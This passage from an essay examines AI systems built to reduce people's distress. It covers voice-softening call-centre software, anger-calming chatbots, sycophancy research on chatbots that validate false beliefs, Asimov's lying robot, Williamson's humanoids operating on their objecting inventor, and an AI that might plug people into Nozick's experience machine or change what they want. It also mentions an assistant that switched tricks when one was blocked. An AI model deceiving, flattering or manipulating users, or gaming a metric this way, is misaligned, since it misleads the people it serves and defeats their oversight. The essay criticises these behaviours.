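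The team, from KAIST in Korea and Delft University of Technology, then recorded an actor playing a customer who keeps demanding a service the company cannot provide. He complained once in a neutral tone and once aggressively. The researchers made three altered copies of each recording, one with the pitch lowered by 50 hertz, one with the pitch flattened into a monotone, and one with both changes. Thirteen people listened to all eight recordings and rated, from 1 to 5, how stressed they felt and how well they understood the content. Eleven were students, and none had worked in a call centre.

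Flattening the pitch significantly reduced stress for both the neutral and the aggressive recording. Flattening and lowering the pitch together also helped with the aggressive recording. The researchers report no significant benefit from lowering the pitch alone. They suggest that the monotone helps because it sounds robotic, so the listener has less sense that a person is talking to her.

The combined change gave the clearest relief from the aggressive voice, but it also moved listeners' impressions of the customer's mood furthest from the original. Flattening alone kept those impressions closer. The researchers found no significant loss of understanding, but with only 13 people rating their own understanding, the study could easily have missed a real loss. For the flattened neutral recording, the difference was just short of significance (p = .053). Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that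 they used recordings instead of live calls and considered only the listener's side.

Even so, the case for softening is better than the case for Resets. The agent can't stop a stranger from shouting, and she probably didn't cause the problem he is shouting about. Being shouted at is one of the circumstances that distress her, and the software removes part of it. Ear defenders similarly reduce the noise that reaches a worker without making the machine quieter. SoftVoice also responds to the caller's conduct by playing up to three stages of automated warnings when he is abusive or stays on the line too long.

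Making a caller sound less angry doesn't solve his problem. If the company has charged him twice, it still owes him money, and the worker now hears less of his anger about it. Some of the workers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed saw a risk in this. One pointed out that customers aren't always angry on purpose and that the worker's response sometimes matters, so hiding the customer's emotions could cause needless conflict. Another wanted the system to show what was going on by some other means. Tone can also show urgency, as when a customer who was polite on three calls raises her voice on the fourth because she can't wait any longer.

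A SoftBank official said in the Asia News Network report that harassment is often hard to distinguish from a legitimate complaint, and recommended removing only the upsetting element while leaving the content. The company then doesn't have to decide which complaints are legitimate, but the software softens justified anger along with abuse. Japan's new duty on employers to protect staff from customer harassment, due to start in October 2026, gives companies a reason to buy such tools, but no comparable reason to shorten the queues or correct the bills that make some callers angry.

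### Chatbots for anger at work

Employers can also try to calm employees through conversation. In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih asked 1,208 full-time employees in the United States to describe, in at least 80 words, something at work that had made them angry. Each person then discussed it with an "expert in emotion regulation" for five rounds of messages, or longer if they wished. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the expert's replies, but the researchers told only some participants that the expert was an AI. The others were introduced to "Emily Carter", a fictional human with a profile picture and LinkedIn page.

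In every group, the chatbot tried to get people to see the event differently. In half of the groups, it first validated their feelings by naming the emotion, affirming it and claiming to share it (one model reply included "I feel concerned too"). Participants rated their anger from 1 to 7 just before and after the chat, and the average fell from 5.31 to 4.10.

| Who the participant thought was replying | Style | Average fall in anger | Rated success at regulating anger (1–7) |
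|---|---|---|---|
| An AI | Reappraisal only | 0.92 | 3.4 |
| An AI | Reappraisal with validation | 1.18 | 3.8 |
| A human expert | Reappraisal only | 1.24 | 4.0 |
| A human expert | Reappraisal with validation | 1.49 | 4.3 |

Validation therefore added about a quarter of a point when people knew they were talking to an AI, but made no significant difference to their negative feelings in general. UCLA Anderson Review's *AI Chatbots That Lead With Empathy Can Help Manage Workplace Anger* concludes that human empathy remains the "gold standard", but the experiment compared the same AI under two labels, human and AI. Li and Shih also excluded 87 people who didn't believe that Emily Carter was human, which may have exaggerated the effect of the human label.

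The total effect of the chats is harder to judge because every participant had one. Participants had just spent several minutes writing about an event that infuriated them, and some of that anger would probably have faded while they waited for the replies. A comparison group that only wrote the description, or that chatted about something else, would have helped to estimate the chats' effect.

The researchers also didn't measure what happened to the problem. For example, a participant might have been angry that her manager had taken credit for her work. A two-point drop in her rating would count as a success even if the manager carried on as before. Li and Shih acknowledge that they measured only immediate effects, so the anger may have returned the next morning. They also cite earlier research in which angry people were more willing to confront unfair situations, but it is unknown whether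 the calmer participants did less about theirs.

The chatbot's instructions have the same narrow focus. For a colleague who makes you angry, they recommend considering that he may have personal problems and need support. That is sometimes true, but the published instructions include no step for finding out whether he did something wrong, or for helping to stop him if he did. Another model reply, for someone whose classmate sneers at her, first suggests that the sneer could be a coincidence. It then allows that the sneer might be real, and recommends ignoring such unkind people if so. Even if her complaint is true, the advice deals only with her reaction.

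The chatbot can still be useful. Someone too furious to write a sensible email may need to calm down first, and many irritations at work really are misunderstandings. The worry is that employers might buy it because it is cheaper than the alternatives. UCLA Anderson Review notes that coaching by managers or outside specialists is often too expensive, and presents the empathetic bot as a possible alternative. A bot is also cheaper than replacing a bad manager, and an employer that looks only at anger ratings before and after a chat can't tell whether it needs to replace the manager.

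### Drugs for the convenience of staff

A nursing-home resident with advanced dementia who swallows a pill with her breakfast has much less choice than a call-centre agent who can postpone her Reset or an employee who can close the chat window. *Chemical restraint* means using a drug to control someone's behaviour for discipline or staff convenience, when no medical symptom requires it. US federal rules prohibit it in nursing homes, but Human Rights Watch found in its 2018 report *"They Want Docile"* that American homes often gave residents with dementia antipsychotic drugs that were not approved for any of their diagnoses, frequently without proper consent. Some staff and relatives said the aim was to make residents easier to manage.

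Here the staff sense the distress, when they notice that a resident shouts, wanders or hits out when someone tries to wash her. She may be in pain, thirsty, lonely or frightened of the stranger undressing her, and may be unable to say which. Finding out takes time, and so does coming back later with a carer she knows. An antipsychotic takes a minute to give and often makes her sleepy and quiet, but if she was in pain, the source of the pain is still there. In the model's terms, the drug may lower *s*, so that she suffers less, or it may only lower *x*, the share of her distress that she shows. An observer can't easily tell which.

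Antipsychotics also increase the risk of death in older people with dementia, and the US Food and Drug Administration requires a warning about this. Doctors have good reasons to prescribe them to some residents, such as a woman whose hallucinations terrify her, or a man who keeps injuring others after staff have tried everything else. But the drugs also quiet a woman with an untreated toothache, so no one can tell from a quieter ward alone which residents had good reason to receive them.

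American regulators tried to discourage overuse of antipsychotics by publishing the percentage of each home's long-stay residents who receive them. The measure leaves out residents with schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette syndrome, because the drugs may be proper treatment for them. This reasonable exception created a loophole. Suppose a home has 100 long-stay residents, none with any of these conditions, and 24 take antipsychotics, a rate of 24%. If the home records schizophrenia for 14 of the 24, its published rate falls to 10 out of 86, or just under 12%, even though all 24 still take the same drugs.

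The inspector general of the US health department found signs that some nursing homes were recording false diagnoses of schizophrenia. *CMS Could Improve the Data It Uses To Monitor Antipsychotic Drugs in Nursing Homes* (2021) compared homes' records with claims to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Many residents recorded as having schizophrenia had no Medicare claims for treating it. *Long-Term Trends of Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (2022) found that these unsupported diagnoses had increased sharply and were concentrated in a relatively small number of homes. Schizophrenia usually begins in early adulthood, so a sudden rise among people in their eighties is suspicious. But a missing claim doesn't prove that a diagnosis is false, since records can be incomplete.

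The second report also found that homes used more anticonvulsants as they used fewer antipsychotics. Anticonvulsants can also sedate residents, but the measure didn't count them. Overall use of psychotropic drugs hardly changed. The switch resembles the booking experiment, where the assistant moved to another trick when one was blocked. Regulators announced audits of schizophrenia diagnoses in 2023. Audits can close that loophole, but even an accurate count of pills wouldn't show whether anyone had found out why a resident was shouting.

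### A helper that cannot be refused

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the state hands out soma, a drug that relieves any unpleasant feeling, and the police spray it as a vapour to break up a riot. Huxley's rulers keep people calm to maintain political stability. Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) is closer to the problem of a well-meant goal, because its robots want only to help.

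The robots, called humanoids, follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They arrive in the town of a salesman named Underhill and offer their services for free. At first they cook, clean and keep order. Since almost any activity can hurt somebody, they then take over driving, tools and most kinds of work, and they watch people constantly to keep them safe. The humanoids improve many circumstances by preventing crime and accidents and removing the need to earn a living. But people with nothing left to do become miserable, and the humanoids treat that misery as one more harm to guard against. They give drugs or brain surgery to those who can't be happy under their care.

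The humanoids' directive prevents them from leaving or giving people back their tools, because people would then get hurt. The protection causes the misery, so as long as it continues, the humanoids can only relieve the misery by changing the people who feel it. A story is not evidence about what real machines will do, but the robots in this one reach that outcome by following a rule, without being malicious or stupid. Adding human happiness to their goal would not prevent it, because they already pursue happiness and operate on unhappy people for that reason.

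Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, invented the humanoids and has been trying to stop them. When his last attempt fails, they take him away for surgery. He comes back cheerful, with no memory of having made them or of any reason to object to them. He sincerely reports that the treatment worked, but he was the person best able to explain what is wrong with the humanoids, and he now thinks nothing is wrong. After seeing this, Underhill assures the humanoid beside him on the drive home that he is perfectly happy and will not need an operation.

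## Changing what people believe, and the experience machine

A new belief can keep someone calm for months, long after the effect of a breathing exercise would have worn off. If the tenant becomes convinced that the mould is harmless, she won't be afraid of it when she wakes up the next morning. On Lazarus's account, her fear contains the judgement that something threatens her child, so it ends when she gives up that judgement.

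An assistant can correct a false belief that frightens her. Suppose she thinks the landlord may evict her for complaining about the damp, but local law forbids it. Once the assistant explains the law, she is less afraid and more likely to complain, which could help get the damp fixed.

The assistant can also choose a kinder description that is just as true. A surgeon who says that nine in ten patients survive an operation gives the same information as one who says one in ten die, but most patients would rather hear the first version. With the mouldy flat, the assistant might say that a doctor can treat the child's cough, instead of dwelling on how many nights the child has spent breathing mould. The assistant could also leave the tenant with a comforting falsehood, either by telling her that this kind of mould never hurts anyone or by not correcting her when she says so herself.

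A kind description can deceive even when every sentence in it is true. Many children do cough in winter, but if the tenant concludes from this that the damp has nothing to do with her child's cough, she is wrong about what matters most. An honest assistant therefore has to consider both whether each sentence is true and what she will believe after reading its reply.

In the distress model, correction and deception can each lower distress by one point for every point they raise a person's belief. Suppose the true state of the flat is 4 and she wants 10, as before, but she has read alarming stories online and believes it is at 1. Her error *e* is −3 and her distress is 9. Learning the truth would lower her distress to 6, and false reassurance could then lower it further, reaching 0 when she believes the flat is perfect. An AI scored on distress has a reason to correct her frightening mistakes,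 but no reason to stop reassuring her once she sees the flat accurately. It also has a reason to leave her comforting mistakes alone, since correcting them would upset her.

Some comforting falsehoods are hard to condemn. A woman with severe dementia may ask every evening where her husband is. If a carer tells her that he died ten years ago, she grieves as if for the first time, and by the next evening she has forgotten. Some carers say instead that he is at work. Nobody can change the circumstances, and she can do nothing with the truth. The tenant, by contrast, needs an accurate view of the mould to decide whether to ring the inspector.

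### Asimov's "Liar!"

In Isaac Asimov's short story "Liar!" (1941), a manufacturing accident has given a robot named Herbie the power to read minds. Like all Asimov's robots, Herbie must not harm human beings. It knows how much an unwelcome truth would hurt someone and counts that hurt as harm, so it tells people what they hope to hear.

Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, is secretly in love with her colleague Milton Ashe. Herbie assures her that Ashe loves her too, and she starts wearing make-up. The mathematician Peter Bogert wants to be director, and Herbie tells him that the present director, Alfred Lanning, has already resigned in his favour. Then Ashe mentions to Calvin that he is getting married. Bogert, sure of his promotion, defies Lanning and learns that Lanning has not resigned. Calvin and Bogert are both more humiliated than they would have been if Herbie had told them the truth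 at the start.

When Calvin comes back in distress, Herbie insists that she is dreaming and will soon wake up in the real world, where Ashe loves her. The robot is trying to restore one false belief with a much larger one, which would give her a reason to distrust everything she sees.

Calvin gets her revenge by showing Herbie that it cannot avoid causing hurt, and Herbie breaks down. Lanning and Bogert want to know what went wrong when the factory built Herbie. Answering would hurt their pride, because a machine would have solved a problem that defeated them, but staying silent would also hurt them, because they badly want the answer.

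Herbie's mistake is partly that it spares people the pain of hearing the truth now without considering the pain of discovering the lie later. A robot that planned further ahead might have told Calvin the truth, or it might have chosen lies she could never check. Asimov's plot depends on people eventually talking to each other and finding out that Herbie lied.

### People who hear that they were right

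The wording of a question often shows which answer its writer hopes for. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when language models give that answer to people seeking personal advice. The preprint reported two experiments, and the version in *Science* (2026) added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

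The researchers first measured how often 11 widely used models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average. The chart labels suggest that this means percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong in all 2,000 posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. One writer had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes GPT-4o's reply, which praised the intention to clean up and blamed the park for not providing bins.

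The 48% figure for general advice counts only replies that explicitly endorsed or criticised the action. For a typical model, that was 885 out of 3,027 replies.

In the experiments, participants either imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a single AI reply, or discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI for eight rounds. The AI affirmed what some participants had done and disapproved of what the others had done. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how affirmation changed these ratings compared with disapproval.

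| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. The affirming replies mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the difference.

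People trusted a reply labelled as AI less, and rated it lower, than the same reply labelled as human, but it changed their judgement just as much. People who saw the adviser as objective were swayed more, and participants often called the affirming AI "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. They also rated affirming replies as better, and were about 13% more willing to come back for advice. The label did matter in Li and Shih's study of anger at work, where a human label made the chat more soothing.

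These results fit the pattern of a comforting falsehood that leaves the cause in place. The damaged friendship is the circumstance, an apology would help to repair it, and a person who believes he did nothing wrong sees no need to apologise. But Cheng and colleagues did not measure distress, so it is only a reasonable guess that the affirmed participants felt less guilty. Nor did the experiments include a neutral reply. Affirmation may have made people surer of themselves, or disapproval may have made them less sure, and the differences in the table can't separate the two. (The researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral comparison hard to design.)

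Another weakness of the live chat is that nobody established who was at fault in the participants' own quarrels. Some participants had probably behaved well, and for them the disapproving AI was the misleading one. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem to the extent that one accepts the judgment of Reddit's readers.

### False beliefs in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, looked for distorted beliefs in ordinary chatbot use. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. One category, "reality distortion potential", was for conversations that could lead the user to form false beliefs. In severe cases, Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information.

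Severe cases were rare, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. But the researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 severe cases daily.

Distortion most often happened through validation. A user brought a belief, the chatbot agreed emphatically, and the user built on it. The chatbot seldom invented the belief itself. These beliefs were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, such as a partner's motives, and the chatbot had heard only one side. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of conversations about software.

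Much of this validation would not have comforted anybody. In one group of severe cases, the chatbot confirmed users' suspicions that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were stalking them, and treated technical glitches as proof. An AI that minimised distress would have a reason to contradict those users, because the belief is terrifying. In another group, the chatbot agreed that users were prophets or divine beings, and an AI that minimised distress would probably agree too. Pleasing people is therefore a different goal from reducing their distress. An AI that aims to please will confirm whatever false beliefs the user already holds, while one that aims to reduce distress will confirm only the pleasant ones.

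User ratings didn't reveal the distortion. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. The share was below average when users had sent a message the chatbot drafted and then regretted it. Users who still believe a falsehood don't know there is anything to complain about, unlike those who regret sending a message.

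Sharma and colleagues used 360 prompts written to invite bad answers to test a model that Anthropic uses to predict which replies are better. Selecting replies by the model's predictions had no clear effect on the share of bad ones, so ordinary training doesn't necessarily make the problem steadily worse.

The rates are rough. The classifier's rating fell within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, so the classifier could often have confused moderate with severe. Its ratings were also based only on the conversation. If a user describes a partner as abusive and the chatbot agrees, the transcript doesn't show whether the description is accurate.

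### Nozick's offer

People living in the world can discover that their beliefs are false, as Calvin does when he learns about the engagement, or as someone in a quarrel might when their friend answers back. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a device that removes this risk. In Nozick (1974), *The Experience Machine*, scientists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You choose your experiences in advance, and once inside you believe they are real.

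Nozick revised the offer in 1989 to remove some easy reasons for refusing it. In the first version, users come out every two years to choose their next experiences. In the second, they enter for life and forget that they have done so. The suppliers in this version are also friendly and trustworthy. In both versions, other people can have machines too, so nobody needs to stay out to help them.

Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug into the machine, and he concluded from this that more matters to us than how our lives feel from the inside. He suggested, for instance, that we want to do certain things, and not just have the experience of doing them. His argument is aimed at *hedonism* about welfare, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. It applies equally to any view on which only mental states count, including one that counts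 only distress.

There are two ways to get from the refusal to the conclusion, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. The direct way is to say that most people value reality for its own sake, and therefore reality is good for them in itself. This doesn't follow, because most people also want to be rich, and someone can live well without wealth. The more cautious version has three steps:

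1. Most people would refuse the machine, although it would give them better experiences than they have now.
2. So they care about something besides their experiences.
3. The best explanation is that something besides experience really does make a life better for the person who lives it.

The third step is open to challenge, since somebody may find a better explanation for the refusal.

The argument can also be made with ordinary cases. Berkovski (2012), in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, discusses a man who never finds out that his wife is unfaithful. If only his feelings count, his marriage is as good for him as a faithful one that feels the same, and many people find that hard to accept. But Berkovski also describes a case that favours the hedonist. Silvio has a tumour without symptoms and dies in a car crash before he notices anything. The tumour seems to have made no difference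 to how well his life went. In both cases a hidden fact never affects the person's experience, yet people may be inclined to judge them in opposite ways.

### An AI with no reason to object

An AI that only minimises negative emotion has no reason to object to the experience machine. If the assistant connected the tenant to it, her distress about the flat would fall to zero and stay there. Ordinary reassurance has to be repeated, because the damp spreads and she may look behind the wardrobe. In the machine she sees only what it shows her, so the damp can spread for years without upsetting her.

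The AI's goal would give it some reasons to hesitate, since the tenant's child would miss her and the machine might break down. Nozick's stipulations remove both reasons, because the child can have a machine too and the machines work. The tenant's horror at the prospect would count as distress, but it would last only the few minutes before the switch, and the AI could avoid it by connecting her in her sleep. If an act is wrong only when it causes undue negative emotion, doing this isn't wrong, because nobody feels anything bad.

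An AI that minimises distress would also accept a much less enjoyable experience machine than a hedonist would. The hedonist values pleasure, so they want the machine to supply experiences such as love, adventure and finishing a novel. An AI that counts only negative emotion could supply an endless, mild and uneventful experience instead, and it would give permanent dreamless sleep the same score.

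### What people choose

Philosophers long took the refusal for granted, and studies have since found that most participants do refuse, as Nozick predicted. In Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), 84% of participants rejected Nozick's original offer. In Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven's *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study* (2018), 71% rejected a shorter version.

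His explanation is less secure, because people may refuse the machine out of *status quo bias*, the tendency to prefer things as they are. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the offer. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a stranger tells you that, by mistake, you have been in an experience machine all your life, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard told some participants nothing about their real lives. He told others that in reality they were in a high-security prison, and a third group that they were rich artists in Monaco.

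| Scenario | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 offer | 84% |
| Shorter version of the offer | 71% |
| Already in a machine, real life unknown | 54% |
| Already in a machine, really a rich artist | 50% |
| Already in a machine, really in prison | 13% |

Only about half of the participants asked the stranger to unplug them, whereas nearly everybody should have if contact with reality mattered far more to people than anything else. More chose to stay when De Brigard added that their real life was quite unlike the one they knew, as status quo bias predicts. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds that a dislike of risk may also influence the choice.

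But the results don't favour hedonism either. Half the participants turned down a rich artist's life, which presumably contains plenty of pleasure. And 54% gave up the only life they had ever known for a real one they knew nothing about, so something drew them to reality despite the pull of the status quo. As a rough illustration, averaging the 84% who chose reality when it was familiar and the 54% who chose it when it was not gives 69%. This would estimate the preference for reality without the bias if the bias were equally strong in both directions and the offers were otherwise alike. But the offers differed, since Nozick's machine promises a much better life and De Brigard's only a familiar one.

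Participants may also have stayed for the sake of the people they knew. Someone who learns that his whole life was a simulation still feels that he has a wife and children in it. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, credits Basil Smith with raising the importance of relationships and proposes testing whether they matter more to people than reality does. If relationships explain the choice to stay, the participants were loyal to people they thought of as real, and their choice doesn't support the view that only feelings count.

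Another problem is that people don't always accept the scenario as described. In Weijers's study, 34% of the participants who refused the machine gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as the fear that the machine would fail. Philosophers are no better at this than laypeople. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* by Löhr (2018) tested both groups and found the same problem in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople. Some participants who refused the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it. They may have thought more clearly about the stranger because they had less at stake, or they may have cared less about what the stranger would lose.

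Weijers tried to design a scenario with fewer such distortions. Participants advised a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so that neither option was more familiar to him. Their opinions split almost evenly. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, takes the variants as evidence that there is no widespread intuition against hedonism.

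Hindriks and Douven instead replaced the machine with pills. Just over half of people would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, compared with 29% who would use the machine, and a large majority would take one that improved their overall functioning. Part of the difference may be that people find the tank and electrodes more repellent than a pill. But the pills also leave people in the world, among their friends and able to act, so Nozick would expect people who care about those things to be more willing to take them. The popularity of the last pill is especially relevant to an AI that targets emotions, because most people seem happy to accept a change to themselves that helps them deal with their lives but are more divided about one that only makes their lives feel better.

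### Silverstein's defence of happiness

Silverstein (2000) argues in *In Defense of Happiness* that even if everyone refused to enter the experience machine, this would not settle what is good for people. He thinks Nozick's argument depends on two meanings of "matters". Something can matter to me in the sense that I care about it, or in the sense that my life goes better because of it. The refusal shows that reality matters in the first sense, but Nozick's conclusion requires that it matter in the second.

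Silverstein imagines that tobacco companies add a chemical to cigarettes that makes everyone crave smoking for its own sake. Smokers get no enjoyment from it, neglect everything else, and refuse a cure because all they want is another cigarette. Nearly everybody has a deep desire to smoke, but it's hard to believe that smoking is good for them. So even when most people desire something as an end in itself, their desire is fallible evidence that it's good for them.

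People may also refuse to enter the machine because they value things other than welfare. A life in a tank looks unattractive and wastes human abilities. Silverstein accepts that these are real losses, but denies that they make the life worse for the person in the tank, who might be doing very well.

In his most interesting argument, he explains where the desire for reality comes from. People learn to want things that have made them happy, and after a while they want them for their own sake. Someone may take up philosophy because she enjoys it and later keep going through months when she doesn't. In the same way, we have repeatedly found that deception ends in suffering, so we have come to want the truth for itself. That desire serves us well in ordinary life, but it misleads us about the machine, where deception never ends in suffering.

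The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this defence requires people to be motivated only by pleasure, and that people who refuse a lifetime of bliss are a counterexample. This objection works against a cruder theory than Silverstein's. He accepts that people want things besides happiness, some of them more than happiness, and his claim is about how they came to want those things.

A better objection is that the origin of a desire doesn't determine the value of its object. A child may learn to love reading because her father praised her for it, but that doesn't show that reading is worthless to her once the praise stops. Silverstein's explanation weakens the refusal as evidence, because people might feel the same reluctance even if reality were worth nothing to them in itself, but it can't show that reality is worth nothing in itself. He also argues that, because all our desires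 grew out of happiness, happiness is probably the only thing good for us in itself. This treats desires as a good guide to welfare, just after the smokers were meant to show how bad a guide they can be. It also relies on a psychological theory that Silverstein largely leaves to psychologists to assess.

If he is right that deception usually ends in suffering, even a hedonist should want an AI assistant to tell the tenant the truth about the mould, because she and her child will probably suffer from the damp later. But this reason depends on the deception failing, so a hedonist has less reason to object to deception as AI systems get better at keeping false beliefs intact.

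### Part of welfare, or only something people want

The evidence supports a modest version of Nozick's conclusion. Many people want contact with reality, and some want it enough to give up a pleasant life they know. It is still unclear whether this contact is also part of their welfare, because habit, misunderstanding and Silverstein's account of desire could each explain why people refuse the machine. None of these has been shown to explain the refusal fully, and the case of the deceived husband still counts against hedonism for anyone who thinks his life is going worse than he believes.

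A hedonist who is troubled by that case could discount pleasures that rest on a falsehood. Berkovski examines a rule under which a pleasure of intensity *i* adds *i* to a person's welfare if the thing she is pleased about is real, and only *i* × *n* if it isn't, where *n* is a fraction well below 1. If *n* is 0.1, a pleasure of intensity 6 at having a dry home adds 6 if the home is dry and 0.6 if it only seems dry. L. W. Sumner's requirement that happiness be informed has a similar purpose. Berkovski objects that anyone who adopts such a rule is no longer a hedonist, since the state of the wall now affects welfare independently of how anyone feels. This is a serious problem for a philosopher defending hedonism, but a designer can still use the rule because she only needs a goal that gives less credit to false comfort.

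The designer doesn't have to wait for philosophers to agree about welfare. Whichever theory of the mother's welfare is right, her child in the damp flat is worse off if she is in a machine or holds the beliefs it would have given her. And if most people would refuse the machine when asked, an AI that connects them anyway acts against their wishes, even if it does them good.

This last objection depends on people's wishes, so it gives no reason to keep the machine from those who want it. About one in six of Weijers's participants didn't reject Nozick's offer. An AI that can influence what people want could also get the others to want the machine before asking them, and then connect them with their consent.

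## Changing what people want: the contented slave and adaptive preferences

An assistant can also bring the tenant's distress to zero by getting her to want less, which lowers *d* in the model. She may then know every relevant fact and still approve of her situation, unlike someone in the experience machine.

People scale down their wants all the time, and often wisely. A runner with a ruined knee takes up swimming, and after a year she no longer misses the marathons. Philosophers who distrust satisfaction as a measure of well-being usually cite the *contented slave*, who is not free but has stopped minding. He is as untroubled as the swimmer, yet something has plainly gone wrong, and it is hard to say what is wrong in his case without also finding fault with the swimmer.

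### How slaveholders produced contentment

Slaveholders in the American South claimed that the people they enslaved were happy. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, wrote in his 1845 autobiography that much of this contentment was fake. Colonel Lloyd, who owned too many people to recognise them all, once met one of them on the road and asked how his master treated him. The man, not knowing that this was Lloyd, said that his master treated him badly and worked him too hard. A few weeks later he was chained and sold to a Georgia slave trader as punishment, and he never saw his family again. Slaveholders also sent out spies to learn what enslaved people thought of them, so when strangers asked, enslaved people nearly always said that they were content. Some Northerners took their singing as further proof of happiness, but Douglass wrote that slaves sang most when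 they were most unhappy. In the model's terms, fear had lowered *x*, the share of their distress that people showed.

Other answers were partly sincere. Douglass never denied having a kind master, and he didn't consider this entirely false, because he judged kindness by the standard of the slaveholders around him. Enslaved people from neighbouring plantations even quarrelled about whose master was richer or smarter.

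Slaveholders also worked directly on what enslaved people wanted. If a man stole molasses, his master might buy a large quantity and make him eat it until the word made him sick. Douglass thought the Christmas holidays had the same purpose. Masters encouraged heavy drinking and bet on who could hold the most whisky, so that people staggered back to the fields thinking liberty was little better than slavery. In *New Relations and Duties*, a chapter of his second autobiography, he added that looking forward to the holidays and remembering them afterwards kept more dangerous thoughts out of people's heads.

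Above all, masters tried to stop slaves from thinking about any other life. When Sophia Auld began teaching the young Douglass to read, her husband Hugh forbade it because reading would make the boy "discontented and unhappy". Douglass learned anyway, partly from white boys to whom he gave bread in return. As Hugh had predicted, what he read tormented him, so much that he envied other slaves their ignorance. He concluded that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one". An AI scored on reducing the boy's distress would have had the same reason as Hugh Auld to stop the lessons.

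Kindness did not have this effect on Douglass. After a year with William Freeland, the best master he ever had, he began planning to escape. When Hugh Auld took his weekly wages of six dollars and gave him back six cents as encouragement, Douglass saw it as an admission that he had a right to the whole sum.

Douglass was one exceptional man writing to help end slavery, and he couldn't know what everyone around him felt. Still, his account suggests that few people fully understood their enslavement and sincerely didn't mind it. The contented slave in philosophy is better understood as a thought experiment than as a description of real people. It bears on AI because a system that could change wants directly could make people contented without whipping them or keeping them from books.

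### Berlin's mistake about freedom

The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin ran into the contented slave while trying to define freedom. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a lecture he gave in 1958, he described negative freedom, which is freedom from interference by other people, as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling one's desires. A reviewer noticed a problem with this, and Berlin explained it himself in the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969). His argument runs roughly as follows:

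1. Suppose that a person is free as long as nobody stops him from doing what he wants.
2. Then a locked door makes a prisoner unfree only if he wants to go through it.
3. So a jailer can free him either by unlocking the door or by conditioning him to love his cell.
4. But a prisoner whom the jailer has conditioned in this way isn't free, so the definition is wrong.

Berlin's corrected definition measures a person's freedom by the options open to him, including those he does not want. On this view, the tenant is free to move only if she could take another flat, however she feels about the mould.

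In the lecture, Berlin compared the Stoic advice to want only what one can have to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off, and then learning to want nothing that requires a leg. He accepted that wanting less might make people happier or more secure, but denied that it made them freer. His argument therefore does not count against the view that only happiness matters. It does show that anyone who holds that view must either give up freedom as a separate value or explain why a well-conditioned prisoner has lost nothing.

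Philip Pettit extends Berlin's point in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011). Pettit argues that if a prisoner can't become free by adapting his wishes to the jailer's, he can't become free by flattering the jailer into opening the door either. In both cases he has changed his conduct or character to suit someone who still has power over him. Pettit concludes that freedom requires that the doors be open and that nobody be able to close them at will.

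Douglass's last months in Baltimore illustrate this. In the spring of 1838, Hugh Auld let him find his own work and keep whatever he earned above three dollars a week, out of which he paid for his board, clothes and tools. In August Douglass went to a religious meeting outside the city and paid late, and Auld ended the arrangement. Douglass had these options for three months, but only because Auld chose to allow them. A tenant who gets repairs by never complaining about anything else is in a milder version of this position. Defenders of Berlin can reply that an option somebody might take away is still available for now, and that Pettit has described a risk to freedom, not its absence. Either way, neither side would accept that the tenant became freer when she stopped minding her situation.

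### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise total welfare, when welfare means getting what one wants. On this view, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't reduce his welfare, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't get them.

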